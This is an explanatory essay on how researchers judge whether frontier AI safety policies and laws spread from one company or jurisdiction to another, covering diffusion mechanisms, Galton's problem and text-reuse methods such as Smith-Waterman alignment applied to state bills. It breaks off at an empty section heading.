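# How to tell whether AI safety rules spread from one place to another

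## What it takes to show that one rule caused another

A frontier safety framework is a document setting out how an AI company will find and manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. No company had published one before September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In late 2025 California and New York made these frameworks mandatory for the largest developers. The European Union also asks for one in its Code of Practice, a voluntary code that details how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state with a law of this kind, and it went further than the other two by requiring a yearly audit from an independent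 third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Several parties claim or are given credit for starting this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months, and that its principles had helped to inform the rules in California, New York and the EU. Williams and Freund largely agree, writing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. METR traces the concept to its own work, and Anthropic partly acknowledges this. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, as METR was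 then called, were developing.

The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of 27 October 2023, gives a different account, in which six companies published their policies "following a request" that the technology secretary had made the month before. The release also says that several firms were already putting "responsible capability scaling" into practice, so Britain has a stronger claim to having prompted the publication than to having originated the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI.

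These accounts could all be partly true, and the timing does little to distinguish between them, because Anthropic's policy, the British request and METR's essay on the idea all date from September 2023.

### Convergence, diffusion and attribution

In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) reported that the Illinois law "mirrors" the Californian and New York ones, and the summary above the article called it "modeled after" them. Anyone can check the resemblance by comparing the three texts, but the texts alone may not show whether the Illinois law was modeled after the others, because that is a claim about how it came to exist.

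Convergence means that rules become more alike, whatever the cause. CSIS measured it by comparing six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the pledges that companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic for legislators. All nine documents contained the same four duties: to keep a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Their scope differed. The EU's heaviest duties begin at models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and its list of harms includes violations of fundamental rights. The California and New York laws begin at ten times as much computation and define catastrophe by mass deaths or damage above a billion dollars.

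Diffusion is a process in which one jurisdiction's or organisation's choice changes the chance that another makes a similar choice. Andrew Karch, in a 2024 guide for the Center for the Study of Federalism, gives nearly the same definition for American states. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion from convergence, which can prompt or conclude a diffusion study, whereas the study itself examines the process. *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005) limits the term to choices that are interdependent but not coordinated. By that definition, the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledges together in May 2024 are not evidence of diffusion. The few that joined later might be, if they joined because their rivals had. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions up to February 2025.

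Diffusion can leave rules quite different from each other, because late adopters rework what they borrow. Karch notes that this is why state laws on charter schools and early voting vary so widely. Governments and companies can also copy each other in dropping a policy, so diffusion does not always make rules stricter. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic gave other companies an excuse to weaken their policies when it removed its implied promise to pause development from the 2026 version of its own.

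Attribution is the most demanding of the three ideas. Attributing a rule to an earlier one means showing that, without the earlier rule, the later one would not exist, would have come later, or would have been different. One of these can be true when the others are false. For example, Illinois might have passed some AI safety law in 2026 whatever California did, but still have taken from California the provision that limits the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

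A small calculation shows how far apart diffusion and attribution can lie. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a state enacts a frontier AI law within two years if California has already done so, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the chance if California has not. Diffusion means that the two differ. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p*<sub>1</sub> is 40 per cent and *p*<sub>0</sub> is 30 per cent. California's law then matters. Yet of every forty states that enact a law after California, thirty would have done so anyway, and the share that owe their law to California is

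(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub> = (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 25 per cent.

This assumes that California's law never discourages another state from passing its own, but it might. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in those states anyway. A legislator elsewhere could conclude that there is nothing left to do. If some states hold back for that reason, 25 per cent is a minimum. Either way, the figure doesn't identify which states make up the quarter, so a statistical study can establish diffusion across fifty states without showing what led to any one law.

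### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

Researchers usually distinguish three ways one government's choice can affect another's, which are learning, competition and emulation. *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the international literature, adds coercion. Telling these apart matters when judging whether one rule caused another, because each should leave different evidence.

Learning means that officials look at what happened elsewhere and update their view of the policy. Karch writes that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, American states learned from one another how to insure poor children at a reasonable cost. If officials are learning, successful versions should spread more than failed ones, adoption should wait until there are results to look at, and the later adopters' hearings and memos should discuss those results. The hearings and memos need careful reading, because politicians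 also learn about politics. If a bill got past the governor and the industry in one state, sponsors in the next can learn from that long before anybody knows whether the law reduces any risk.

State lotteries spread partly through competition, because residents were driving across the border to buy tickets and their home states wanted the money back. If competition is the cause, a government should respond to places with which it shares customers, firms or taxpayers and ignore distant ones, and its fiscal estimates should mention the lost revenue. Competition can also stop a rule from spreading. Karch gives the example of labour and environmental regulation, which lawmakers may avoid for fear that businesses will leave.

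In emulation, governments copy a policy more because of who has it than because of how well it works. A Californian legislator may look to New York before neighbouring Oregon because New York seems more like California, and Republican states may follow other Republican states on voter identification. If emulation is at work, governments should copy places that are similar to them, prestigious or run by the same party. They should start before the policy's results are known, and they may copy details that serve no purpose in the new setting.

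Coercion requires one party with the power to pressure another. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and treated pressure from state governments as coercion. Coercion ought to be the easiest mechanism to trace, because there should be a statute, a funding condition or a threat, and adoptions should follow its deadline and fall off when it is withdrawn. Coercion can also discourage adoption. A federal executive order of December 2025 outlined limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, so any state that held back afterwards may have been responding to the federal government and not to the example of its neighbours.

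Several mechanisms can operate at once. Shipan and Volden found all four in the same set of cities, with small cities imitating larger ones while nearby cities competed. Legislators who feared losing business may therefore also have learned from other places.

### Galton's problem and the rival explanations

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs among some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. He took the correlations he found as evidence of general laws of social development. Francis Galton, the statistician who presided over the institute, asked how many of the 350 were independent cases. If some peoples had taken their customs from a common source, Tylor was counting copies of one original as separate observations.

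Social scientists still call this Galton's problem. Three states, the EU and twelve companies look like they have made sixteen separate judgements that a published AI safety framework is a good idea. If most of those judgements derive from one document, far fewer than sixteen are independent. Diffusion researchers have the opposite problem, because they want to find copying, and anything else that makes governments act alike can be mistaken for it. Similar governments also tend to have ties to each other (homophily), which makes it even harder to tell influence from resemblance.

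Places may adopt similar rules because each responded separately to the same problem, just as people along a street open their umbrellas within seconds of each other when rain starts, without needing to copy each other. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) uses both umbrellas and applause as examples. Concertgoers decide for themselves to clap at the end of a piece, but they do so because they share a convention about when to clap. For AI, the equivalent of the rain would be the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which, as CSIS recounts, safety rose to the top of the agenda for policymakers and developers in many countries at once. An example of a shared convention would be a state legislator in 2026 assuming that a frontier AI law naturally contains a published framework, without having any particular earlier law in mind. If this explanation is right,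 adoptions should cluster after alarming events, and the rules should agree more closely in their aims than in their wording.

A common source is a third text, event or group of people that shaped two rules, so that they match although neither caused the other. The clearest candidate is the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation that Executive Order 14110 used to mark out frontier models. CSIS finds that this threshold remains the reference point for most state bills. The EU's negotiators also used it as a benchmark, although they settled on a lower figure. If the New York and California laws share the threshold, that is weak evidence that either state took it from the other, because both could have taken it from the order.

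The hardest rival explanation to exclude is that the same people wrote or lobbied for both rules. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, gives model bills (templates for legislators to adapt) to lawmakers across the country, and Karch credits it with helping to spread "Stand Your Ground" self-defence laws. The AI policy community is small. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, and soon afterwards became chair of the group working on risk mitigation for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report that California's governor commissioned after the veto. Both men also worked on the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). CSIS adds that the same few companies lobbied everywhere,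 and that some campaign groups active on both sides of the Atlantic had the same funders.

A California state senator, the British technology secretary and Anthropic were using the same vocabulary before any of the later laws existed. A footnote to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) cites discussions of responsible scaling by all three, and METR had itself been advising "several parties" on the subject.

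CSIS concludes from facts of this kind that the frameworks "evolved together" and that the EU probably did not export its model. The overlap makes that plausible, but it shows only that a common source was available. A person who works in two places can also carry a rule from one to the other, and Karch counts such go-betweens among those who make diffusion happen. The answer again depends on whether the same person would have pressed for the same text in Brussels if California had never considered a bill. For Bengio, part of the answer is clear. He took up the European work after the Californian bill had failed, so what he brought to it did not depend on an enacted Californian law.

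### The rules in question and four claims about them

"Norm" here covers statutes and other government orders, official codes such as the EU's, pledges made at summits, and policies that companies write for themselves. These norms differ in who can change them and what happens to a party that ignores them. They also differ in what counts as adopting one, which can affect who came first. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, but New York's governor didn't sign the RAISE Act until December, three months after. Companies also keep revising their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions of Anthropic's from 1.0 to 3.4, so anyone who claims that the policy was copied has to say which version.

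| Date | Instrument | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | Company policy |
| October 2023 | Six companies' safety policies, published at Britain's request | Company policies |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, United States | Government order |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom | Summit declaration |
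| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Summit pledge |
| June 2024 | AI Act, European Union | Statute |
| September 2024 | SB 1047, California (governor's veto) | Failed bill |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Summit |
| July 2025 | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, European Union | Official code |
| September 2025 | SB 53, California (signature) | Statute |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act, New York (signature; amendments in March 2026) | Statute |
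| July 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois (signature; in effect from January 2027, framework and audit duties from January 2028) | Statute |

Four claims of influence connect these instruments:

1. California's SB 53 led other states, New York and Illinois first among them, to enact similar laws.
2. The European Union's AI rules shaped AI laws in other parts of the world.
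3. The international summits, above all the one in Seoul, led companies to publish safety frameworks.
4. Rival companies, and later regulators, copied the earliest company frameworks.

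## How copied wording is detected and what it proves

Legislators seldom record where they found the text of a bill, but they do publish the bill, so comparing wording is usually the first test of a claim of influence. If a passage in the Illinois law matches one in California's SB 53 word for word, copying probably explains the match. The match alone doesn't establish who copied, from which text, or whether Illinois would have acted differently without a text to copy.

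Researchers call such matches text reuse. Most of their tools for finding it come from plagiarism detection, and the best known comes from genetics.

### Four measures of similarity

*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two state bills on the same subject. Alaska's begins "section 1.AS44.99 is amended" and continues "by adding new sections to read: article 6. compact for a balanced budget". North Carolina's begins "chapter 143 is amended" and continues "by adding a new article to read: article 80. compact for a balanced budget". Anyone can see that the bills are related, but a computer needs a rule for identifying such matches.

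The simplest rule is to count shared n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. The longest run these two passages share is five words, "compact for a balanced budget". Counting n-grams is fast, but a single inserted word breaks a run in two. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) used n-grams only as a filter, comparing two sections of bills in detail only if they shared at least five ten-word runs. On these passages alone, the Alaska and North Carolina bills would fail that test.

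Cosine similarity ignores word order altogether. It counts how often each word occurs in each text and compares the two lists of counts, *A* and *B*:

cos(*A*, *B*) = Σ *A*<sub>i</sub>*B*<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ *A*<sub>i</sub>² × √Σ *B*<sub>i</sub>²)

The result is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no word in common. The Alaska passage has 17 different words, each used once. The North Carolina passage has 14 words used once and two, "a" and "article", used twice. The top of the fraction is 15 and the bottom is √17 × √22, or about 19.3, so the similarity is 0.78. Shuffling the words in either passage would not change the score. The *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, which the Data Science for Social Good fellowship programme built to trace state bills, avoids cosine similarity for this reason and because the measure compares whole documents. One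 page from a lobbyist would hardly change the score of a 900-page bill.

Sentence embeddings depend less on exact wording. A neural network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and it is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The cosine formula then compares the lists. This can catch a paraphrase, but a high score doesn't always mean that two passages share an idea. In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) had people grade pairs of congressional bill subsections whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.85. Of the 4,721 pairs left after they removed boilerplate, 51 per cent shared no policy idea.

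Smith-Waterman local alignment, a method from genetics, takes word order into account but allows small differences. It finds the two passages, one from each document, that match best after a penalty is subtracted for each mismatch and gap.

Kim and colleagues also compared alignment with language models that they had trained on the human grades. On subsections, the best models scored about 77 on F1, a 100-point accuracy measure, and Smith-Waterman alignment scored 38. The gap was smaller on whole sections, where the model assigned 52 per cent of pairs to the right grade and alignment 43 per cent. Both sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.58 with the human grades, so alignment put pairs in roughly the right order even when its estimate of their closeness was wrong.

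The measure closest to meaning may not be the best one for attribution. An embedding also registers the likeness between rules whose drafters reached the same duty separately. Those drafters are much less likely to have reached the same forty words, so exact wording is better evidence of copying, though meaning is the better guide to convergence.

### One alignment by hand

Before running Smith-Waterman, a researcher chooses how to score a matching word, a mismatch and a gap, where one text has a word and the other has nothing. Linder and colleagues added 3 points for a match and subtracted 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap. They took these values from earlier work that had tested different settings on 165 bills in which experts had marked the reused text.

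The algorithm lays the words of one bill down the side of a grid and the words of the other along the top. Each cell holds the score of the best alignment that ends at that pair of words:

*M*<sub>i,j</sub> = max { *M*<sub>i−1,j−1</sub> + *s*(*a*<sub>i</sub>, *b*<sub>j</sub>), *M*<sub>i−1,j</sub> + *g*, *M*<sub>i,j−1</sub> + *g*, 0 }

Here *s* is 3 if words *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> match and −2 if they don't, and *g* is the gap score of −3. The zero lets an alignment begin anywhere, so the different openings of the two bills don't lower the score. The highest-scoring cell in the grid marks the end of the best alignment, and tracing back from it to a zero recovers the rest of the alignment.

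| Alaska | North Carolina | Step | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is amended by adding | is amended by adding | 4 matches | +12 | 12 |
| (nothing) | a | gap | −3 | 9 |
| new | new | match | +3 | 12 |
| sections | article | mismatch | −2 | 10 |
| to read: article | to read: article | 3 matches | +9 | 19 |
| 6. | 80. | mismatch | −2 | 17 |
| compact for a balanced budget | compact for a balanced budget | 5 matches | +15 | 32 |

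Stopping at "adding" would have given 12 points, and the five words about the budget would have given 15 by themselves. Accepting one gap and two mismatches to join everything up gives 32. (In their full analysis Linder and colleagues charged more for opening a gap than for extending it, because someone who edits a bill often inserts several words at once.)

The running score reached 19 before the first word about a budget. More than half of the final score comes from the standard wording for amending a state code, which would be just as likely to appear in two bills about fishing licences.

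### Discounting boilerplate

Wilkerson and colleagues dealt with standard legal wording by having people label examples of it, training a classifier on the labels and throwing out whatever the classifier recognised. Linder and colleagues objected that hand-labelling is expensive and that wording is seldom purely procedural or purely substantive. They reduced each score according to how ordinary the matched words were:

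*S*\* = *S* × (1 − *c*)

The corrected score is *S* × (1 − *c*), where *S* is the raw alignment score and *c* is the average cosine similarity between the matched text and 1,000 other alignments drawn at random. If two bills have a raw score of 100 and their shared text has an average similarity of 0.6, the corrected score is 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40. A match with the same raw score but more unusual language, with an average similarity of 0.1, would have a corrected score of 90.

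Whether a phrase counts as ordinary depends on where the random sample comes from. A phrase like "frontier developer" would be rare in a sample from every field of state law, so it would keep most of its weight. In a sample of only AI bills, it would look like boilerplate, and the correction would remove some of the wording that might show descent from California's law.

### How well alignment finds related bills

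Linder and colleagues applied the method to about 500,000 bills from American state legislatures between 2008 and 2015. Comparing every pair of bills was infeasible, so they first used a search engine to pick the 500 most similar bills for each one. This produced about 225 million alignments, with a median score of 18. About 1.3 million scored above 100, and only 43,000 scored above 1,000.

Linder and colleagues tested whether high scores indicated similar policies by checking them against someone else's judgement of which bills were related. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which provides research to state lawmakers, publishes tables of bills by subject. The researchers took 1,000 bills from 34 of these tables, aligned every pair from different states, and measured how well the score predicted whether two bills came from the same table. About 6 per cent of the roughly 490,000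 pairs did.

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that belong together, and recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the method flags. Raising the cut-off usually improves precision but lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance across all cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1. Alignment scored 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06. Alignment's lead over cosine similarity is statistically significant, but it is small for a method that takes so much more computing.

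Above a score of about 100, precision was very high and recall was close to zero. Linder and colleagues attribute this to how rare related pairs are. When 94 pairs in 100 are unrelated, a cut-off low enough to catch most of the related ones also lets in many false matches, so the cut-off has to be high. The tables are probably another reason, because they group bills by subject, and two legislators can write bills on the same subject without sharing a sentence. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills are related, but a low score is hardly evidence either way.

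A further test compared text reuse with a map of which states tend to follow which, which other researchers had inferred from the order in which states adopted policies over 35 years. Pairs of states linked on that map had total alignment scores 0.44 standard deviations higher than other pairs, or 46 per cent higher in a second version of the model. This is some evidence that shared text and diffusion go together. But the model controlled only for how many years of bills each state had supplied. States with similar politics or economies could both adopt policies in sequence and write similar bills, so that similarity (homophily) might explain part of the link.

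Sharing a party is one such resemblance. Among pairs of bills by Republicans in different states, 0.66 per cent scored above 100, against 0.43 per cent among pairs by Democrats. Linder and colleagues read this as a sign that Republicans have a broader common agenda. Wider use of model bills by Republicans would produce the same figures, so the scores can't show which explanation is right.

### Where the Affordable Care Act came from

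Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law often called Obamacare, using a short bill on mortgage subsidies for service members. The Senate replaced the mortgage provisions with 906 pages on health care. The bill's official history therefore reveals very little about the law's origins, which is why Wilkerson and colleagues chose to study this law.

They split every version of every bill from the 2009–10 Congress into sections, 119,704 in all, which makes 7.2 billion possible pairs. The ten-word filter cut these to 1.6 million. Three people then read 3,400 alignments involving the Act and judged whether each contained a shared policy idea, defined as a grant of legal authority to do or require something. About 16 per cent did. A cut-off score of 1,046 caught 97 per cent of the shared ideas, although about a third of what it flagged was wrong, mostly boilerplate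 that the classifier had missed. They scored single characters rather than words, so this cut-off is not comparable with a score from Linder and colleagues. Recall looks far better here than in the test on state bills because the readers saw only pairs that already shared a good deal of text, which would exclude any provision that had been thoroughly rewritten.

Of the Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 bills introduced earlier in the same Congress. Only four of those bills became law. The closest matches were with the health bills that congressional committees had worked on that year, but 124 sections also matched bills published before the first of the committee bills. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the Act.

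One provision requires large employers to give nursing mothers break time and a private place to express milk. Its text matches two bills from 2009, one by Senator Jeff Merkley and one by Representative Carolyn Maloney. Maloney says on her website that the provision came from her bill, which confirms a source suggested by the matching text. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that the confirmation matters, writing that "text reuse methods cannot establish causality" and that their specific claims rested on assumptions and context.

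### Which legislatures copy

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) examined why some states rewrite a borrowed policy while others copy its wording. They collected nearly 400 laws on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, including "stand your ground" self-defence laws and safe haven laws, which let a parent legally give up a newborn. For each adopting state, they calculated the cosine similarity between its law and that of every earlier adopter, and kept the highest score on a scale from 0 to 100. Only states that adopt a policy have a text to compare, so the researchers used a two-stage model that first estimates the chance of adoption and then estimates the amount of copying, allowing for that selection.

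States with less professional legislatures, meaning shorter sessions, smaller staffs and lower pay, copied more. The model predicts a score about 21 points higher for New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature on the index, than for California, which has the most professional. With a different index, the gap was 14 points. Spending on staff seemed to matter most, but that result was not statistically significant in a version of the model with weaker assumptions. Scores were about nine points higher where an interest group had circulated a model bill.

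Later adopters also had higher scores, which Hansen and colleagues interpret as states settling on a common text over time. Some of the rise may come from how the score is calculated. The thirtieth state to adopt is scored by the highest of 29 comparisons, and the highest of 29 numbers will tend to exceed the highest of three even if later states copy no more than earlier ones.

A law can be almost entirely copied and still differ on a point that decides whether somebody goes to prison. Oklahoma's "stand your ground" law scored 88 against Florida's, yet Oklahoma had extended the right to use deadly force to workplaces. Indiana's safe haven law scored 71 against Texas's, and the two differ on the age of the child and on whether the parent's identity is protected.

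California has the most professional legislature in the country on this index, and Illinois is well above the average. Legislatures like these tend to rewrite what they borrow, so a moderate similarity score between their frontier AI laws would be weak evidence that the two states worked independently.

### From a match to a cause

Similarity scores can't show which of two texts copied the other. The cosine of *A* with *B* equals the cosine of *B* with *A*, and an alignment scores the same whichever bill comes first. Researchers need dates to decide who could have copied whom. Dates can rule out a text that did not exist when a law was written, but they can't show that the law copied an earlier one.

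Publication dates can also mislead, because drafts circulate before anyone publishes them. Across the whole 2009–10 Congress, Wilkerson and colleagues found 44,000 matches above their cut-off. Counting only matches between a law and bills introduced before its enactment left 3,860. Even in these cases, they warned, the other bills may have borrowed from the bill that became law, which had often been public for months before it was enacted. They suggest looking only at what changed in a bill after its first version, and checking whether the changes match texts that appeared in the meantime. For New York's RAISE Act, which has versions from before and after California's SB 53, that means comparing each version separately with SB 53.

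Matching wording doesn't show whether one text copied the other or both copied a common source. The Legislative Influence Detector found that a Wisconsin abortion bill of 2015 was almost identical to a Louisiana bill of 2012, apart from details like "16" for "sixteen". Wisconsin may have copied Louisiana, or both may have used a template, which is why the tool also searches 2,400 model bills from lobbyists and campaign groups. That collection can only hold templates that someone has found. Hansen and colleagues could find no model bill for six of their 12 policies, and they concede that some groups keep theirs private. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, by Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, describes a system that groups bills with shared text and reconstructs a standard version of that text. The reconstruction can suggest what a hidden template contained, though a cluster of states copying one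 early adopter might yield much the same text.

Influence can also leave no matching text. The fellows who built the detector say that it misses bills rewritten to avoid detection. The Affordable Care Act's requirement that individuals buy health insurance had appeared in Republican bills in 1993 and in the Massachusetts reform of 2006. Mitt Romney, then governor of Massachusetts, said that he got the idea from the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A search limited to the bills of 2009 and 2010 could not have found these earlier sources. A legislature that studies another state's law and deliberately does the opposite has also been influenced by it, but its text will score low for similarity.

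### Odd phrases, exact numbers and inherited errors

In 2014 the governor of Missouri vetoed a bill on background checks for people who help the public buy health insurance, because it cited the wrong federal statute. The American Legislative Exchange Council's model bill contained the same mistake. According to the veto message, which Fischer quotes on the watchdog site PR Watch, Kansas had repeated the mistake and Arizona had corrected it.

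A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared good idea because independent drafters have no reason to make it. The strength of a clue is the chance of finding it if the drafter copied, divided by the chance of finding it if the drafter worked alone. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 90 per cent of legislators who copied California's law would require a published safety framework, and that 60 per cent of those who had never read it would too. Finding that requirement in a new law multiplies the odds of copying by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If a copier keeps a wrong cross-reference half the time and an independent drafter makes the same mistake once in a thousand, finding the mistake multiplies the odds by 500.

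The Missouri error proves only that the text was derived from some document containing the error. Missouri and Kansas share it because both used the model bill, and neither had to read the other's text. Arizona's text also came from the model bill but lacks the error, so the absence of the error doesn't prove that a text was written independently.

Copied wording occasionally includes the name of its source. The American Prospect (2012) reported that Rachel Burgin, a Florida representative, had apparently forgotten to remove from her resolution the paragraph about free markets and limited government that the American Legislative Exchange Council puts in all its model resolutions. Her resolution asked the federal government to cut corporate taxes, according to ThinkProgress, a progressive news site.

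Out-of-date details can also reveal copying. The trade agreement that Britain and the EU concluded in December 2020 describes Netscape Communicator, a program whose last major release came out in 1997, as modern e-mail software. It also recommends encryption settings that were no longer secure. BBC News' *Brexit deal mentions Netscape browser and Mozilla Mail* traced the same words to a 2008 EU law. Nobody would have written them afresh in 2020. Commentators blamed a tired civil servant, but the British Home Office replied that the paragraphs set out legally prescribed measures, which would make the copying deliberate. The outdated details show where the text came from, but not why it was copied.

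Shared numbers are good evidence of copying when they are arbitrary. A 30-day deadline in two laws is weak evidence, since people reach for round numbers, but an unusual figure with no obvious rationale would be harder to explain by chance. The standard measures handle numbers badly. Hansen and colleagues deleted all numbers before comparing texts, and in the alignment worked out above, changing "6." to "80." lowered the score by 5 points, the same as any other changed word. A bill that copied California's law but lowered the computing threshold tenfold would score almost as high as an exact copy, although it would cover many more developers. Furnas, in *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, makes the same point about replacing "shall" with "may", which can turn a duty into an option. Furnas's version of the algorithm subtracts fewer points for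 swapping words with related meanings. That helps detect paraphrase but could make a change from "shall" to "may" even harder to see, so somebody still has to read the matched passages.

### What translation does

If a Korean law were a sentence-by-sentence translation of a European one, word alignment would give the pair a score close to zero. Translating both into English first only partly solves the problem, because the translator then chooses the wording. The translator may use different synonyms in a faithful copy, or the same stock English phrases in two unrelated laws.

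Embedding models trained on several languages can compare meanings directly, but similar meaning may not indicate copying, because independent drafters often mean the same thing. Features that survive translation are better evidence, such as thresholds, the order of items in a list, the sequence of articles and mistaken cross-references. Exact matching can still work for EU law, which is published in 24 languages. A drafter in Chile or Brazil can copy from the official Spanish or Portuguese text of the AI Act, so researchers can compare that version with the national bill word for word.

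### AI drafting tools

The studies of state bills described above all use texts written before 2016. Since then, language models have become a new shared source of wording, because drafters in different places can ask the same model for a first version.

Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, measured how much an AI writing tool can make texts more similar. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a button that writes a draft from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before users in Australia, so Australia served as a comparison group. Corpus and colleagues converted each petition into an embedding and averaged the similarity of all pairs posted in the same country and week. Access to the tool raised that average by 0.056, or 23 per cent, from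 a base of 0.240. They estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions posted by people with access. Verbs like "implement" and "establish" also became more common in petition titles.

The comparison with Australia is fairly strong evidence that the tool caused the change. It is much less certain how far the figure applies to legislation. Every petition writer used the same model with the same hidden instructions, while legislative staff may use several models and will usually edit the result. Petitions also cover a wide range of subjects, whereas bills on frontier AI are much more alike to begin with. And embeddings measure similarity in meaning and style, so the study doesn't establish whether AI drafting produces the long runs of identical words that Smith-Waterman scores highly.

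It would still be unwise to apply a cut-off chosen on bills from 2010 to bills from 2026 without checking it. One way to check is to measure how much similarity has risen among recent bills on unrelated subjects, where nobody suspects copying, and to treat that rise as the new background level.

AI tools also make it harder to trace the source of a bill's wording. A model with SB 53 in its training data might reproduce parts of the California law for a legislator in another state who has never read it. California would then have shaped the bill, but nobody interviewed in that other state could say so.

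Language models can also help hide copying. The fellows who built the Legislative Influence Detector took some comfort in thinking that lobbyists would have to rewrite their bill for every state to evade it, but a language model can now do that rewriting in seconds.

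## What wording shows about American AI bills and guidance

American legislators introduced at least 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 of them in Congress and the rest in the states. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) searched these bills for text from three model bills. The researchers work at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on some of the same legislation.

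Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly wrote one of the three models. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, published another, called the Online Civil Rights Act. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC).

### Twenty-five matches

Pham and colleagues split each text into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. They used a fuzzy match to compare the rest, giving each pair a percentage that falls as more insertions and deletions are needed to turn one sentence into the other. They counted a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 per cent or more against it.

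The method works well on a case where the origin is known. In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), the same researchers write that the Lawyers' Committee model was explicitly the foundation for the AI Civil Rights Act, a US Senate bill of September 2024. The matching sentences appear in almost the same order in both texts, with a gap where the Senate bill left out the model's title on data security.

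| Model bill | Published or finalised | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matching bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | March 2024 (by the press) | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each, Washington 1 |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

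Twenty-five matches among 1,804 bills is 1.4 per cent, but that figure probably understates copying. Roughly 30 per cent of the bills deal with task forces, and nobody would expect those to match a template about hiring software. Pham and colleagues put 319 bills in a group that imposes consumer-protection duties on developers and users of AI. If all 21 matches with the Workday and Lawyers' Committee models fell in that group, the share there would be 6.6 per cent. A search for three templates also can't find a state that copied another state's own bill. Langehennig and Roney (2026) define "AI bill" differently and found 3,124 among about 1.45 million state bills.

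The dates make it hard to read the table as a record of influence. Nine of the 25 matching bills date from a year when the model was unpublished for all or most of the year. Three bills from 2023 share text with Workday's model, which was first made public in March 2024. Pham and colleagues say they cannot explain this, but that Workday may have shown legislators its draft privately, or the bills may have influenced the draft. They analysed only the latest version of each bill, so a bill introduced in 2023 could also have gained the shared text through an amendment in 2024.

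### Where the count and the reporting disagree

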